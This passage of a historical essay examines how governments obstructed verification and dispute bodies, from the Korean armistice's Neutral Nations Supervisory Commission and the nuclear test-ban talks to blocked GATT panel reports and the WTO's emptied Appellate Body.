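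Some had warned the Court that a negative answer would endanger the many arbitration clauses drafted on the same model. The judges replied that drafters had often provided for a deadlock over the third member but seldom for a party's refusal to appoint its own, and that the few who did must have thought interpretation alone could not solve that problem. They considered the risk small because each party normally wants its own commissioner, but a party that expects to lose may prefer an empty seat. The judges also accepted that a properly formed commission could give a valid decision after a member withdrew, so a state could prevent a decision more easily by never appointing a commissioner than by appointing one and then recalling him.

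Later drafters closed this gap with a *default appointing authority*, an outside official who fills any seat that a party leaves empty. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, if the responding state in an arbitration names no arbitrator within 30 days, the other side can ask the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to do so. When the Philippines brought a case in 2013 and China refused to take part, the president filled the empty seats. The arbitrators gave their award in 2016, but China rejected it and did not comply. Without such an authority, one state can still empty a whole body by blocking appointments, as the United States has done with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body.

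The three governments may at first have sincerely believed that they had no duty to appoint commissioners, and three judges voted against the majority in March 1950. Their continued refusal after the March opinion is harder to explain this way. The opinion was only advisory, but they could have appointed commissioners to argue that no dispute existed. By refusing, they made sure that no neutral member would rule on that argument.

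### Two against two in Korea

The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953 forbade both sides to bring in reinforcements. Each could replace soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 arrivals a month, and could replace lost or worn-out aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition piece for piece. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance, and each side nominated two of its four members. The United Nations Command, the American-led force in the South, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and its Chinese allies nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea.

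The Commission had inspection teams at five ports of entry on each side and ten mobile teams to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Each team was half from one pair of countries and half from the other. Nobody had a casting vote, so in effect the two blocs had to agree before any inspection. The Commission reported to a military body with five officers from each side, which could not break a tie either. Hansard's *UN Commission North Korea Obstruction* records a British minister telling Parliament in May 1954 that a vote of two against two prevented any action.

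As examples, the minister cited five UN Command requests that the Polish and Czechoslovak members had blocked. Between November 1953 and January 1954 the Command asked four times for an investigation into whether the communist side was holding South Korean prisoners of war in its own army units. In February it asked for inspections at named places where it believed combat equipment had entered the North illegally.

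The fixed teams in the North could work but saw little. According to Jonsson, inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. At the railway station of Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, described an inspection at Sinuiju station that found many boxes of apples. Both sides also had to report the troops and equipment they brought in, and their totals by the end of February 1954 differed enormously.

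| Reported as brought into Korea | UN Command | Communist side |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 2,434 | 0 |
| Armoured vehicles | 62 | 0 |
| Weapons | 8,189 | 1 |
| Personnel | 180,364 | 9,836 |

The minister said that Chinese forces in Korea were at least as numerous as those of the UN Command. An army of that size could conceivably have replaced only one weapon in seven months, but a working inspectorate would have checked whether it had.

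The airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border, was one of the few places a mobile team visited. On 12 October 1953 the UN Command requested an inspection there, citing intelligence that North Korea had brought in crated jet fighters after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members questioned whether such a shipment was possible, argued that a side could refuse a mobile team and complained of a formal mistake in the request. The team reached Uiju two days later. It found no crates but, according to the British minister, saw many new combat aircraft. The Swiss member asked for the base's log, which might have shown when the aircraft had arrived, but did not get it. The Czechoslovaks proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the Commission reported nothing.

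Records that Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea, later found in the Czech foreign ministry's archives show that the disagreement was manufactured, though at the time it could have passed for an honest dispute about a thin case. His paper in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (Hays and Polišenská, eds., 2018) describes about 100 secret meetings in the Commission's first year, of which records of some fifty survive. Typically a Chinese officer opened the meeting and told the Polish and Czechoslovak members what line to take at the next day's session. On the day of the Uiju request, the officer Bi Ti Lun told them to contest the need for an inspection and to delay the team's departure. "We need to gain time," he said, though he also warned against giving anyone a pretext to accuse them of delaying without reason. A week later the Czechoslovak delegate complained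 that the Chinese and North Koreans had wasted the 46 hours they had been given, in which they could have cleared the airfield.

The objections to the Uiju inspection were manufactured, because the members who raised them had received them from one of the accused parties before seeing any evidence. Later instructions also suggest this. On 15 April 1954 Sweden and Switzerland announced that they were reconsidering their part in the Commission. A week later the Chinese told the Polish and Czechoslovak members not to obstruct inspections, although the evidence had not changed. That August Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, urged them to keep the Commission busy so that nobody could call it useless, and to make sure the Americans would be blamed if it collapsed.

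Obstruction does not prove that everything it hid was a violation. At a meeting in February 1954, the Chinese and North Koreans explained that the North was importing defence-related factories from the Soviet bloc and that the enemy must not learn how fast it was building. A government that fully obeyed the armistice might also have wanted to keep that secret. The Polish and Czechoslovak governments did not always share North Korea's view. Ivanov (1955), the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, recorded that Poland favoured a Swedish and Swiss plan to reorganise the Commission while North Korea's foreign minister was still unsure about it. According to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, the Czechoslovaks also complained in internal reports of false information and poor assistance from the North.

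Some writers have argued that Sweden and Switzerland served the Americans in much the same way. Smetánka rejects this, and the evidence mostly supports him. Washington did want to use them. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* contains instructions to persuade the Swiss and Swedes to withdraw or cut back their teams, which would justify removing the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors from the South's ports. But Jonsson reports that both countries refused to withdraw on American terms, even though they thought the Commission useless. The UN Command's own record was also poor. Grafström found it careless in its reports on equipment, and from April 1954 the Command imposed restrictions on inspectors in the South like those in the North.

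The inspections ended because the UN Command stopped allowing them. South Korean authorities had already warned the Commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country, saying they could not guarantee their safety. On 31 May 1956 the Command's senior representative, General Robert Gard, suspended the armistice provisions on inspection in the South, blaming northern violations and obstruction by the Polish and Czechoslovak members. The Commission withdrew its teams from both halves of Korea by 12 June. The suspension also broke the armistice, which allowed amendments only by mutual agreement. In June 1957 the Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, a month after the American secretary of state announced that atomic warheads would go to South Korea.

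By that time, according to Jonsson, American officials had been arguing for more than two years about whether they could justify dropping the ban, because northern violations were hard to prove. They lacked proof because the inspectorate could not report. China and North Korea had gained from the obstruction, but they also lost by it, since they wanted the Commission to remain and ended up facing an opponent free to rearm. The Commission survived without inspectors. Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007) reported that Swedish, Swiss and Polish delegates were still meeting at the border, although North Korea had not recognised the armistice since 1991.

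### New seismic data in Geneva

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, starting from a technical report that Eastern and Western experts had agreed on that summer. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the report recommended a worldwide network to detect explosions by sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals. The hardest task was to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. One method used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every station should record a push first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so a clear initial pull at any station shows that the event was an earthquake. If the signal is faint, background noise can hide the first movement, and the event remains a suspected explosion.

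According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the experts had based their conclusions about underground tests on extrapolations from a single explosion. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. On 5 January 1959 its negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the results were discouraging. The first-movement method worked less well than the experts had thought, and the number of earthquakes a year as strong as an explosion of a given size was about twice what they had thought. The network could therefore identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, instead of 5 (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). To restore the original threshold, it would need more stations and more inspections on Soviet soil.

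The Americans presented these findings without saying what changes they wanted, and two days later asked for a technical working group to study them. Tsarapkin refused, arguing that a working group would only delay the conference, that somebody could always discover new information, and that political talks needed a fixed basis. He said the future control organisation could deal with the new data once it was set up. He also charged that the Americans were using the data to justify ten times as many inspection groups as the experts had contemplated. The negotiators had adopted four treaty articles in their first 28 meetings. They adopted no more until the 72nd, when they hurried three through on the day before a recess.

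Jacobson and Stein's account of American motives does not suggest a plan to stall. President Eisenhower's first reaction was that the government must tell the truth to the Russians and the public. Officials could not have kept the seismic data secret, since many seismograms were public and opponents of a ban could have leaked the rest. Some in the State Department thought the government would never agree on reasonable proposals to go with the data, and that any proposals it did agree on might be demanding enough to end the talks. On 19 January the United States and Britain also dropped their demand that a ban should last only if there was progress on other disarmament, a concession that a government playing for time had little reason to make.

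American opponents of a ban did cite the data as proof that they had been right all along. Jacobson and Stein think scientists on the other side also let their hopes affect their advice, and that the advisers behind the 1958 report may have wanted a more orderly world so much that they did not qualify their conclusions as the evidence required. If so, the 1959 data partly corrected an earlier error in the opposite direction. This was hard for politicians to notice because the scientists usually answered in numbers, and a threshold of 5 kilotons sounds more certain than one experiment can make it.

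A slow decision could also give a rival government good reason to suspect bad faith if it saw only the delay. A later working group on high-altitude tests accepted nearly all the American proposals, but the American ambassador still took a month and a half to endorse its report because agencies in Washington were deeply divided.

Late in 1959 the Soviet side agreed to a meeting of experts on the new seismic data. Harold Brown, an American physicist at the meeting, summarised it in a telegram to McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet experts accepted better instruments but rejected the Nevada results. They also refused the American criteria for deciding which tremors would qualify for inspection, although Brown thought these were as optimistic as the science allowed. He reported no agreement on any technical point of substance. Brown was on one side of the dispute,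 but both sides had an interest in the answer, because the more tremors qualified, the more Soviet territory would have been opened to foreign inspectors.

Tsarapkin made a fair point that new information never stops coming. A party that wants delay can always ask for another study, so a treaty needs a date after which the evidence is settled for the time being. But a fourfold rise in the threshold was too large to leave for later. The Soviet plan of 1958 would have required Soviet, American and British agreement on all the organisation's important decisions, so Moscow could have vetoed the additional stations. The dispute over seismology was therefore partly about who would run the organisation.

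### Three administrators in place of one

The original Soviet plan had no chief executive. Citizens of the host country would have run the detection posts, with one "controller" from the other side at each. The Western powers wanted an internationally staffed system under a single executive, with most decisions made automatically or by some form of majority vote. In December 1958 the Soviet Union accepted a single administrator, working under a commission of the three nuclear powers and four elected states. In return, it was assured that the administrator could not order an on-site inspection of a suspicious underground event without a specific instruction from the commission.

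On 21 March 1961 the Soviet delegation withdrew its consent to a single administrator. It proposed a council of three instead, with one member each from the Soviet side, the Western side and the uncommitted countries, which could act only if all three agreed. Newspapers called this the "troika". Any inspection would have needed the approval of a representative of the country under suspicion.

John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, set out the American objections that April in a memorandum reproduced in the US State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State*. He wrote that the council would in effect nullify independent inspection, and that the same arrangement would make any wider disarmament agreement unreliable. He also linked the council to a Soviet campaign to replace the UN Secretary-General with three officials, which he saw as a threat to the UN. He believed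 Moscow wanted to drag out the talks until it could merge them with general disarmament negotiations due to begin on 31 July. Meanwhile, an informal, unverifiable halt to testing would continue to restrain the United States.

The British government confirmed in May 1961 that each of the three members would have a veto (Hansard, 1961). It also rejected a version in which two of the three could decide. That version would have removed the Soviet veto, but the minister objected in July that "impartial servants of an international organisation" should carry out the treaty instead of representatives of rival interests (Hansard, 1961). Under the majority version, whenever the blocs disagreed, the neutral member would in practice have been the administrator, but would have had to persuade one bloc's representative before acting. Arms-control agreements have mostly left inspection to the parties themselves,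 but less so when one party challenges another. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), an analysis produced in a short research sprint, found that institutions set up or used by the treaties made up about a fifth of the verification arrangements in a set of 31 agreements, but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications.

The Soviet Union argued that no impartial administrator existed. TIME reported in 1961 that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, traced this view to the 1960 crisis in the Congo. The newly independent country had called in UN troops that July. In September, when its president dismissed the Soviet-backed prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, UN officials closed the airports and the radio station in the capital. The closures hurt Lumumba more, because the president could still broadcast from a neighbouring country, and they hindered Soviet help for him. Moscow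 blamed the UN's Swedish Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld. Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, told the test-ban talks that his side was "never again going to be caught with a neutral". In a memorandum of June 1961, the Soviet Union argued that there could be no neutral men, and that inspection of any country that still had armed forces would always involve espionage.

This complaint had some substance. A single official who commands troops or inspectors makes choices that favour one side or the other, whatever he intends, and the Soviet bloc could expect to lose votes on those choices. The troika would have protected the Soviet Union from a hostile administrator by preventing any administrator from acting against it, but it would not have made the administrator more impartial.

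*Nuclear Test* (Menzies, 1961) makes the most detailed contemporary case that the troika proposal was a stalling tactic. Menzies, Australia's prime minister, firmly supported the Western position. He quoted Tsarapkin saying in January, February and June 1960 that the two sides could always find a neutral person acceptable to both. He also listed the West's concessions since the troika was proposed. The Western powers had accepted equal numbers for the two blocs on a control commission of four Soviet, four Western and three neutral members, and in late August 1961 they offered to let a simple majority of the commission dismiss the administrator. The Soviet bloc and two neutrals could then have removed an administrator they distrusted. The day the West completed these offers, Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded four devices within six days. Menzies argued that these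 tests required long preparation and showed that the Soviet part in the talks had for some time been a sham.

The dates also fit a sincere change of mind. Tsarapkin's last quoted statement in favour of a neutral administrator came in June 1960, a month before the UN went into the Congo. Khrushchev first demanded three Secretaries-General that September, and Soviet delegates then raised the idea in talks on both Laos and the test ban, so it was not invented to stall one negotiation. The proposal also returned to the Soviet position of 1958, when Moscow wanted all three nuclear powers to agree on every important decision. The Soviet government prepared tests while negotiating, which shows that it was ready for the talks to fail, but it could also have distrusted a neutral administrator. The evidence for manufactured dissent is much weaker here than in Korea, where written instructions to delay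 survive.

In June 1961 Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, advised rejecting the troika and offering to ban tests only in the atmosphere and under the sea, with perhaps two control posts (*Memorandum From the Ambassador to the Soviet Union (Thompson)*). According to Jacobson and Stein, Senator Albert Gore had said in 1958 that the United States could police an atmospheric ban with its own instruments. In 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each relied on its own means to detect violations. The treaty created no inspectorate, so no party could leave a seat empty or veto an inspection. It also left the Soviet Union and the United States free to keep testing underground, the only environment where they had needed inspectors.

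## Trade disputes: blocked panel reports and appeals to a body without judges

The three governments that refused to appoint commissioners in 1950 prevented any ruling on their conduct. In trade disputes, independent experts usually did hear both sides and reach a finding, but the losing government could then stop it from taking effect.

### How a complaint moved through GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in force from 1948, was a treaty in which governments capped their tariffs and promised not to discriminate against one another's goods. Its drafters expected an International Trade Organization to run it, but the US Congress never approved that body, so the agreement had little procedure for disputes beyond its Article XXIII. Article XXIII required a government that believed another had denied it a benefit of the agreement to complain to that government first. If that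 failed, it could take the dispute to the members as a group, who could investigate, rule and, in serious cases, let the complainant retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions.

Members worked out the remaining steps through practice. According to *Dispute Settlement in GATT* (Davey, 1987), a complainant whose talks failed asked the GATT Council for a panel. The Council was open to every member and met about once a month. The complainant had no absolute right to a panel, and the accused government could argue that it was too early for one, but the Council nearly always agreed in the end if the complainant persisted. Both sides had a say in choosing the panellists, who were mostly trade officials, many of them stationed in Geneva. The panel heard both sides and wrote a report, which became a ruling only when the Council adopted it. If the loser did not comply, the complainant needed the Council's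 permission to retaliate.

The Council took all these decisions by positive consensus, and the accused government had a seat on it. That government could therefore block the panel, the report and the retaliation by objecting itself, whereas a party to the Korean armistice needed a friendly inspector to dissent on its behalf.

The treaty did not require consensus. Article XXV allowed decisions by majority vote, and in 1991 Chile's delegate reminded the Council of this and said members should not be afraid to use it (GATT minutes). They kept to consensus. Footer (1997), in *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making*, distinguishes consensus proper, in which members negotiate until they have removed the points in dispute, from an absence of objections, which often means that nobody decides anything. Members had reasons to prefer consensus despite that risk, since a majority could have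 outvoted the United States or the European Community but could not have made either of them change its laws.

### The Section 337 case

Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 allows an American company to ask the US International Trade Commission to keep out imports that infringe its patents. A company could challenge an import either there or in federal court, but had to go to federal court to challenge a domestic rival's product. Du Pont, an American chemical company, used Section 337 to obtain an order barring aramids, a type of strong synthetic fibre, made by the Dutch company Akzo.

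The European Community complained to GATT in April 1987, and the Council agreed to a panel that October. Du Pont and Akzo settled, but the Community continued because it objected to the procedure itself. *Decision on Panel Ruling Against U.S. Put Off Till Next Meeting* (Raghavan, 1989), a journalist's report from Geneva, lists the panellists as a New Zealand ambassador, a law professor from New York and a former judge of the European Court of Justice, so it is very unlikely that either side planted them. In November 1988 they found that the procedure treated imported goods less favourably than domestic ones, and that GATT's exception for enforcing patent law did not excuse this.

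The Council first discussed the report on 8 February 1989. The American delegate argued that the report's reasoning went far beyond this case and raised wider questions about how countries organise their trade laws. The Community replied that the panel had already considered all these points. Several delegations that broadly agreed with the panel still wanted time for their governments to read the report, so the United States was not alone in wanting the first postponement.

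The United States blocked adoption again in March. By April the Community had answered the American objections in writing, and at least 14 other members spoke in its support, but the American delegate said his government was still studying the report's broad implications (Raghavan (1989), in *U.S. Again Blocks Panel Ruling on Section 337 Proceedings*). In May the United States circulated a written reply and blocked the report a fourth time.

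At the June meeting, the American delegate gave a different kind of reason. He said that senior officials had reviewed the report and knew of no acceptable way to reconcile it with domestic commercial and political interests. Adopting it would be hypocritical, he said, since there was no present prospect of carrying out most of it (GATT minutes). The Community's delegate thanked him for his honesty but complained that the case was sliding into limbo, and pointed out that the United States insisted that others follow the procedure. Japan said that such delays were becoming normal.

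The earlier American objections may have been sincere, since the panel's reading could have affected other laws. The June objection would have applied even to a flawless report. It has more merit than it first seems, because an administration that cannot change a law without Congress does some harm by promising to change it. But if the Council had accepted it as a general principle, any government with a reluctant legislature could have refused any ruling.

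On 7 November 1989 the United States let the Council adopt the report, without joining the consensus. *U.S. Allows Adoption of Adverse Panel Ruling, but Won't Abide* (Raghavan 1989) reports that the United States said only Congress could change Section 337, and that the best opportunity would be the legislation to implement the Uruguay Round. In those trade negotiations, then under way, Washington was seeking stronger protection for patents. The Community and others welcomed the adoption but rejected the link between changing Section 337 and the Uruguay Round.

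The adoption changed little at first. In 1991 Japan complained to the Council that the United States had opened a new Section 337 investigation against a Japanese company. The United States replied that its officials had been working on an amendment since January 1990, but that the government would not excuse patent infringement by no longer enforcing existing law. Congress amended Section 337 in 1994. *Separate but Equal* (Shriver, 2015) calls the amendment a direct but delayed attempt to conform to the panel's report. Its changes included removing the fixed time limits on investigations (FindLaw, *Changes to U.S. Copyright Under GATT*).

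| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Complaint to panel's finding | 19 months |
| Finding to adoption by the Council | 12 months |
| Adoption to change in the law | about 5 years |

Blocking the report therefore accounted for about one year of the delay, which lasted more than seven years. Most of the remaining delay came after the United States had stopped objecting. The Community could in principle have asked for permission to retaliate, but the Council would also have had to grant it by consensus. At the same November meeting, the United States blocked retaliation in another case it had lost. A panel had ruled against the "Superfund" tax, which was higher on imported than on domestic petroleum. Members had adopted that ruling more than two years before, and the Community's request to retaliate had been waiting about 18 months. The Americans said Congress might still act and that foreign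 exporters had suffered no material harm, because importers paid the tax.

Other large traders delayed compliance too. In 1991 the Community's delegate counted at least five adopted rulings whose losers were waiting for the Uruguay Round. Japan, Canada and the United States had each lost one, and the Community itself had lost two. He argued that waiting was sometimes reasonable, for instance where governments were renegotiating the rule at issue and would otherwise have to change their laws twice. He conceded that this did not excuse breaches of the rule against discriminating between imported and domestic goods, which Section 337 broke, because that rule was not under negotiation. The American delegate called his categories self-serving, and Australia's said that such exercises would only cause more delay.

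### How often governments blocked reports

Most losing governments didn't use their veto. At a June 1989 meeting, the United States held up the Section 337 report for the fifth time but accepted a ruling against its sugar quotas. The Community accepted two rulings on apples, and Norway accepted one on apples and pears, although opponents there had collected more than 200,000 signatures against it (Raghavan 1989, *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law*).

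The other report blocked that day had gone against the complainant. The panel had rejected Canada's claim that Japan's tariffs discriminated against certain Canadian lumber. Canada said that the panel had relied too much on how an importing country classifies goods in its tariff, and too little on whether the goods were alike. New Zealand, Australia and Argentina shared some of these worries, which suggests that the objection had substance. Japan called Canada's objection an attempt to reopen a case already heard, and the Community complained of an impression that a report was good only if the complainant won. The Council adopted the report the following month.

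GATT's *Minutes of Meeting* (1989) contains the Director-General's figures on complaints under Article XXIII. Governments had made 82 since January 1980, out of 140 since GATT began. Panels had reported on 37 of the 82, and the other 45 had been settled, had lapsed or were still before panels. Of the 37 reports, 32 at least partly favoured the complainant, three went against it and two recorded a settlement. The Director-General said that complainants won over 90% of cases, which is right if the two settlements are excluded (32 of 35). He also said that most delays arose before members had set up a panel or after it had reported. Panels took about eight months on average, within their nine-month limit, but settling their membership and terms of reference took close to three months instead of the permitted 30 days.

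The number of unadopted reports is a poor guide to how many reports governments blocked. The World Trade Organization, GATT's successor, lists 136 GATT reports in its database *Reports*, and nobody seems to have sought adoption for many of the early ones. Of 15 consecutive entries, mostly from the 1950s and early 1960s, members adopted five and did not adopt two, and the other eight have no record of submission. Most of those eight came from consultations on subjects such as coffee and tea, so there was no losing party to veto adoption. Counting unadopted reports would also miss one of the best-known blocks, the Section 337 report, which the United States held up at five meetings but which counts as adopted.

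Blocking became more common in the 1980s. Chang (2007), in *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, tries to explain that surge with a model in which a government has more reason to block a ruling when the law behind it is more open to dispute. The model fits the lumber case and the early American objections to the Section 337 report, but not the objection of June 1989.

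The possibility of a veto must also have affected cases that never reached a report. A government that expected a veto would have had reason to accept a weak settlement or not to complain at all. This may partly explain why complainants had a high success rate. The Director-General took the high rate as a sign that governments examined their cases carefully before complaining, but they may also have chosen cases in which the accused would find a veto embarrassing. The number of blocked reports doesn't reflect either effect. Davey judged in 1987 that the system had resolved recent disputes reasonably well, but still proposed strict limits on one party's right to block.

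### The reform of 1995

The United States often blocked panel reports, but it was also among the governments most frustrated by blocking. According to *Crisis at the WTO* (Lehne, 2019), it reacted in the 1980s and early 1990s by threatening unilateral sanctions, which alarmed its trading partners. Congress made a more effective dispute system one of its main aims for the Uruguay Round (International Trade Administration). In the eventual bargain, the United States got rulings that the losing party could not block and accepted a ban on unilateral sanctions in return.

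Members had already taken a partial step in April 1989, with new procedures that, in the Community's view, made it nearly impossible to block a panel before it reported. The Uruguay Round agreements, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, dealt with the later stages. Their Dispute Settlement Understanding gave decisions on disputes to a Dispute Settlement Body of all members and introduced negative consensus for setting up a panel, adopting its report and authorising retaliation. The accused government could now stop any of these only if every other member, including the complainant, also objected.

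| Step | Time allowed | What the accused can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between the parties | 60 days | Refuse to settle |
| Request for a panel | Granted at the second meeting at the latest | Object once |
| Choice of panellists | 20 days, after which either side can ask the Director-General to choose | Object to names |
| Panel's work | Normally 6 months, at most 9 | Argue its case |
| Adoption of the panel's report | 60 days after circulation | Appeal |
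| Appeal | Normally 60 days, at most 90 | Argue the law again |
| Adoption of the appeal ruling | 30 days | Nothing, unless all members object |
| Compliance | A "reasonable period", with 15 months as a guide | Use the whole period |
| Permission to retaliate | 30 days after that period ends | Ask an arbitrator to check the amount |

The Director-General's power to choose panellists closed the gap that had defeated the peace-treaty commissions. Members still use their right to object once to a panel request, which can delay the panel until the next meeting but cannot prevent it. The European Union objected to a Russian request in July 2026 (European Union, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026).

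Appeals were new. Some panel reports had been criticized for poor legal reasoning, and under GATT a government could block a bad report. Lehne explains that members wanted another remedy once reports took effect almost automatically. They created a standing Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom would hear each case, to review the panels' legal interpretations. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts Appellate Body rulings by negative consensus too.

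The new system received many more complaints than the old one. Members filed 586 between 1995 and August 2019, which led to more than 250 panel reports and about 140 Appellate Body reports by Lehne's count. That is about 24 complaints a year, compared with about 8 a year under Article XXIII in the 1980s. The comparison somewhat overstates the reform's effect, because the WTO had more members than GATT and its rules also covered services and intellectual property. Better evidence of the reform's effect is that members have never used negative consensus to reject a report.

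Governments could still benefit from delay after the reform. WTO remedies generally apply only to the future, so a government that loses a case and complies by its deadline usually owes nothing for the harm done before then. Under the limits in the table, a government that uses every stage can keep an unlawful measure for well over two years. The Appellate Body also increasingly exceeded its 90-day limit on appeals, which carried no penalty, and each overrun let the losing government keep its measure for longer.

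### Emptying the Appellate Body

The Understanding left appointments to the Appellate Body under positive consensus, so a single government can block one. Members serve four years and can serve a second term. The Understanding requires that vacancies be filled as they arise, but it names no one else to fill them when an appointment is blocked. From 1995 to 2019 the Dispute Settlement Body appointed 27 people and reappointed 17 of them, mostly without trouble.

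Governments used their veto to influence the choice of judges long before any of them used it to shut the body down. In November 2007 Taiwan held up a Chinese candidate, presumably because of its political conflict with China. The United States refused to support a second term for two of its own nationals, Merit Janow in 2007 and Jennifer Hillman in 2011. According to Lehne, it thought neither had supported American positions enough, particularly in disputes over duties on unfairly priced or subsidised imports. A former US Trade Representative complained about American members who took pains to show their independence by ruling against their own country. In 2013 the United States demanded an interview with the European member before his reappointment, and some governments worried that this would weaken the judges' independence. In 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South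 Korea, objecting to "abstract discussions" in his rulings.

These actions fall between selecting a verifier and intimidating one. A judge who knows that a government will review the judge's first-term rulings before allowing a second term has a reason to avoid displeasing it. This could shift verdicts in doubtful cases without any visible interference. But the seats were filled, and the Appellate Body continued to hear cases.

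Since mid-2017 the United States has blocked every appointment to the Appellate Body. At first the dispute seemed to be about obscure points of procedure, but by August 2018 the United States was accusing the body of general overreach. The terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019, so from the 11th the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

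A government that loses a World Trade Organization dispute can now delay enforcement by filing a notice of appeal, a step known as "appealing into the void". Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending for as long as the Appellate Body has no judges. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) explains that without an adopted report, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot supervise compliance or authorise retaliation. The Dispute Settlement Understanding sets a 90-day limit on appeals but does not specify what happens to the panel's report if the limit passes.

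Lehne describes the result as a return to the situation before the WTO existed. But the losing party is better off in one way than it was under GATT, because it has to file an appeal only once. When the United States blocked the Section 337 report, its delegate had to defend the block at one Council meeting after another, against growing criticism, and the United States gave way within ten months of the report's circulation.

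### Who has appealed into the void

The United States made the first such appeal within days of the body's closure, in a dispute with India over steel duties that the two governments settled in 2023. By April 2025, according to WTO figures in Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*, 32 panel rulings had been appealed this way. The United States was the accused party in 11 of these cases and the complainant in two, and the other 19 were between other members. Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, says that most panel reports have been appealed to the closed body.

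At least one more appeal has followed. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled that the United States had broken WTO rules by offering larger tax credits to clean-energy projects that used American materials (Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*). On 24 February the United States appealed the ruling and blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal backed by 130 members to begin choosing new judges (Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). In July the European Union was still asking for the seats to be filled.

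Governments that want the Appellate Body back have also taken advantage of its absence. In 2020 the European Union, one of the proposal's sponsors, filed an appeal that no judges were there to hear, after losing to Russia over how the EU calculated duties on unfairly priced imports. China, in the same position as Canada in the lumber case, did so in 2021 after losing its complaint about American duties on solar panels. A government may sincerely want a working court and still not want to be bound by a ruling while its opponents avoid theirs.

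### American reasons for the block

Hart and Murrill, lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, set out the US case against the Appellate Body. The US Trade Representative's office accuses it of ignoring the 90-day deadline, letting judges finish cases after their terms end, and reviewing panels' findings of fact when it was supposed to review only their legal conclusions. The office also objects to the judges giving advisory opinions on questions they didn't need to answer to resolve a dispute, and treating earlier rulings as binding precedent. Its main complaint is that the judges have added to or reduced WTO members' rights without their consent, especially on subsidies, duties on unfairly priced imports and technical standards for products.

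Some of these complaints are accurate. The Appellate Body did miss its deadlines, and other governments share some of the American concerns. The body's defenders answer that it lacked resources, that the agreements are vague, and that interpreting a treaty always leaves room for judgement. All its living former members wrote in 2016 that a government's disagreement with a ruling does not show that the judges exceeded their powers.

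The history suggests that the American objections are largely sincere. In 2021 American officials said they had been raising them for more than 16 years. They had complained about missed deadlines even in cases that the United States won, which a government that only wanted to escape particular rulings would have had little reason to do. The Obama administration blocked individual judges, the first Trump administration blocked all of them, and the Biden administration continued the block while linking it to talks on reform.

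Yet the United States also gains from the block whenever it loses a case, because it can insist on reform for as long as it likes while its unlawful measures stay in force, and the delay does it little harm. Whether its dissent is manufactured matters less here than it did in Korea, because the effect on the winning party is the same either way. The American legal objections would have been easier to separate from American interests if Washington had agreed to accept panel rulings, or some other form of appeal, while the argument continued.

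### The interim arrangement

In April 2020 the European Union and a group of other governments notified the WTO of an interim appeal arrangement, to last until the Appellate Body works again. It relies on a different article of the Understanding, which lets two parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. The participants have agreed in advance to arbitrate appeals in disputes among themselves. Three arbitrators from a standing list of ten hear each appeal, with the same 90-day target. Their award binds the parties without a vote by the Dispute Settlement Body, so neither party can block it by preventing its adoption.

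The arrangement now covers more than 50 WTO members, including China, Japan and the European Union's states, counted separately. It has had few cases. In the first, Colombia appealed against a panel's finding on its duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and the arbitrators ruled largely in the European Union's favour in December 2022. There could be few appeals because the arrangement is of little use, or because a losing party has less reason to appeal when it cannot stall.

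The arrangement's main limit is that it binds only governments that have joined, and the United States has not. China, which brought the complaint about American tax credits, belongs to it, but Washington still appealed into the void. To put pressure on non-participants, the European Union changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate against a government that appeals a panel's ruling into the void and refuses arbitration. This brings back some of the self-help that the 1995 bargain was meant to replace, although a panel must have ruled first.

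### What negative consensus left open

Negative consensus solved the problem it was designed for, because a government that loses before a panel can no longer block the report by objecting. The two other vetoes that the United States used in the 1980s are also gone. But the rule works only when there is already something to approve, such as a panel report. If members do nothing, the report takes effect, but a vacant judgeship stays empty because no candidate has been chosen. Appointments therefore need a rule that also selects the candidate.

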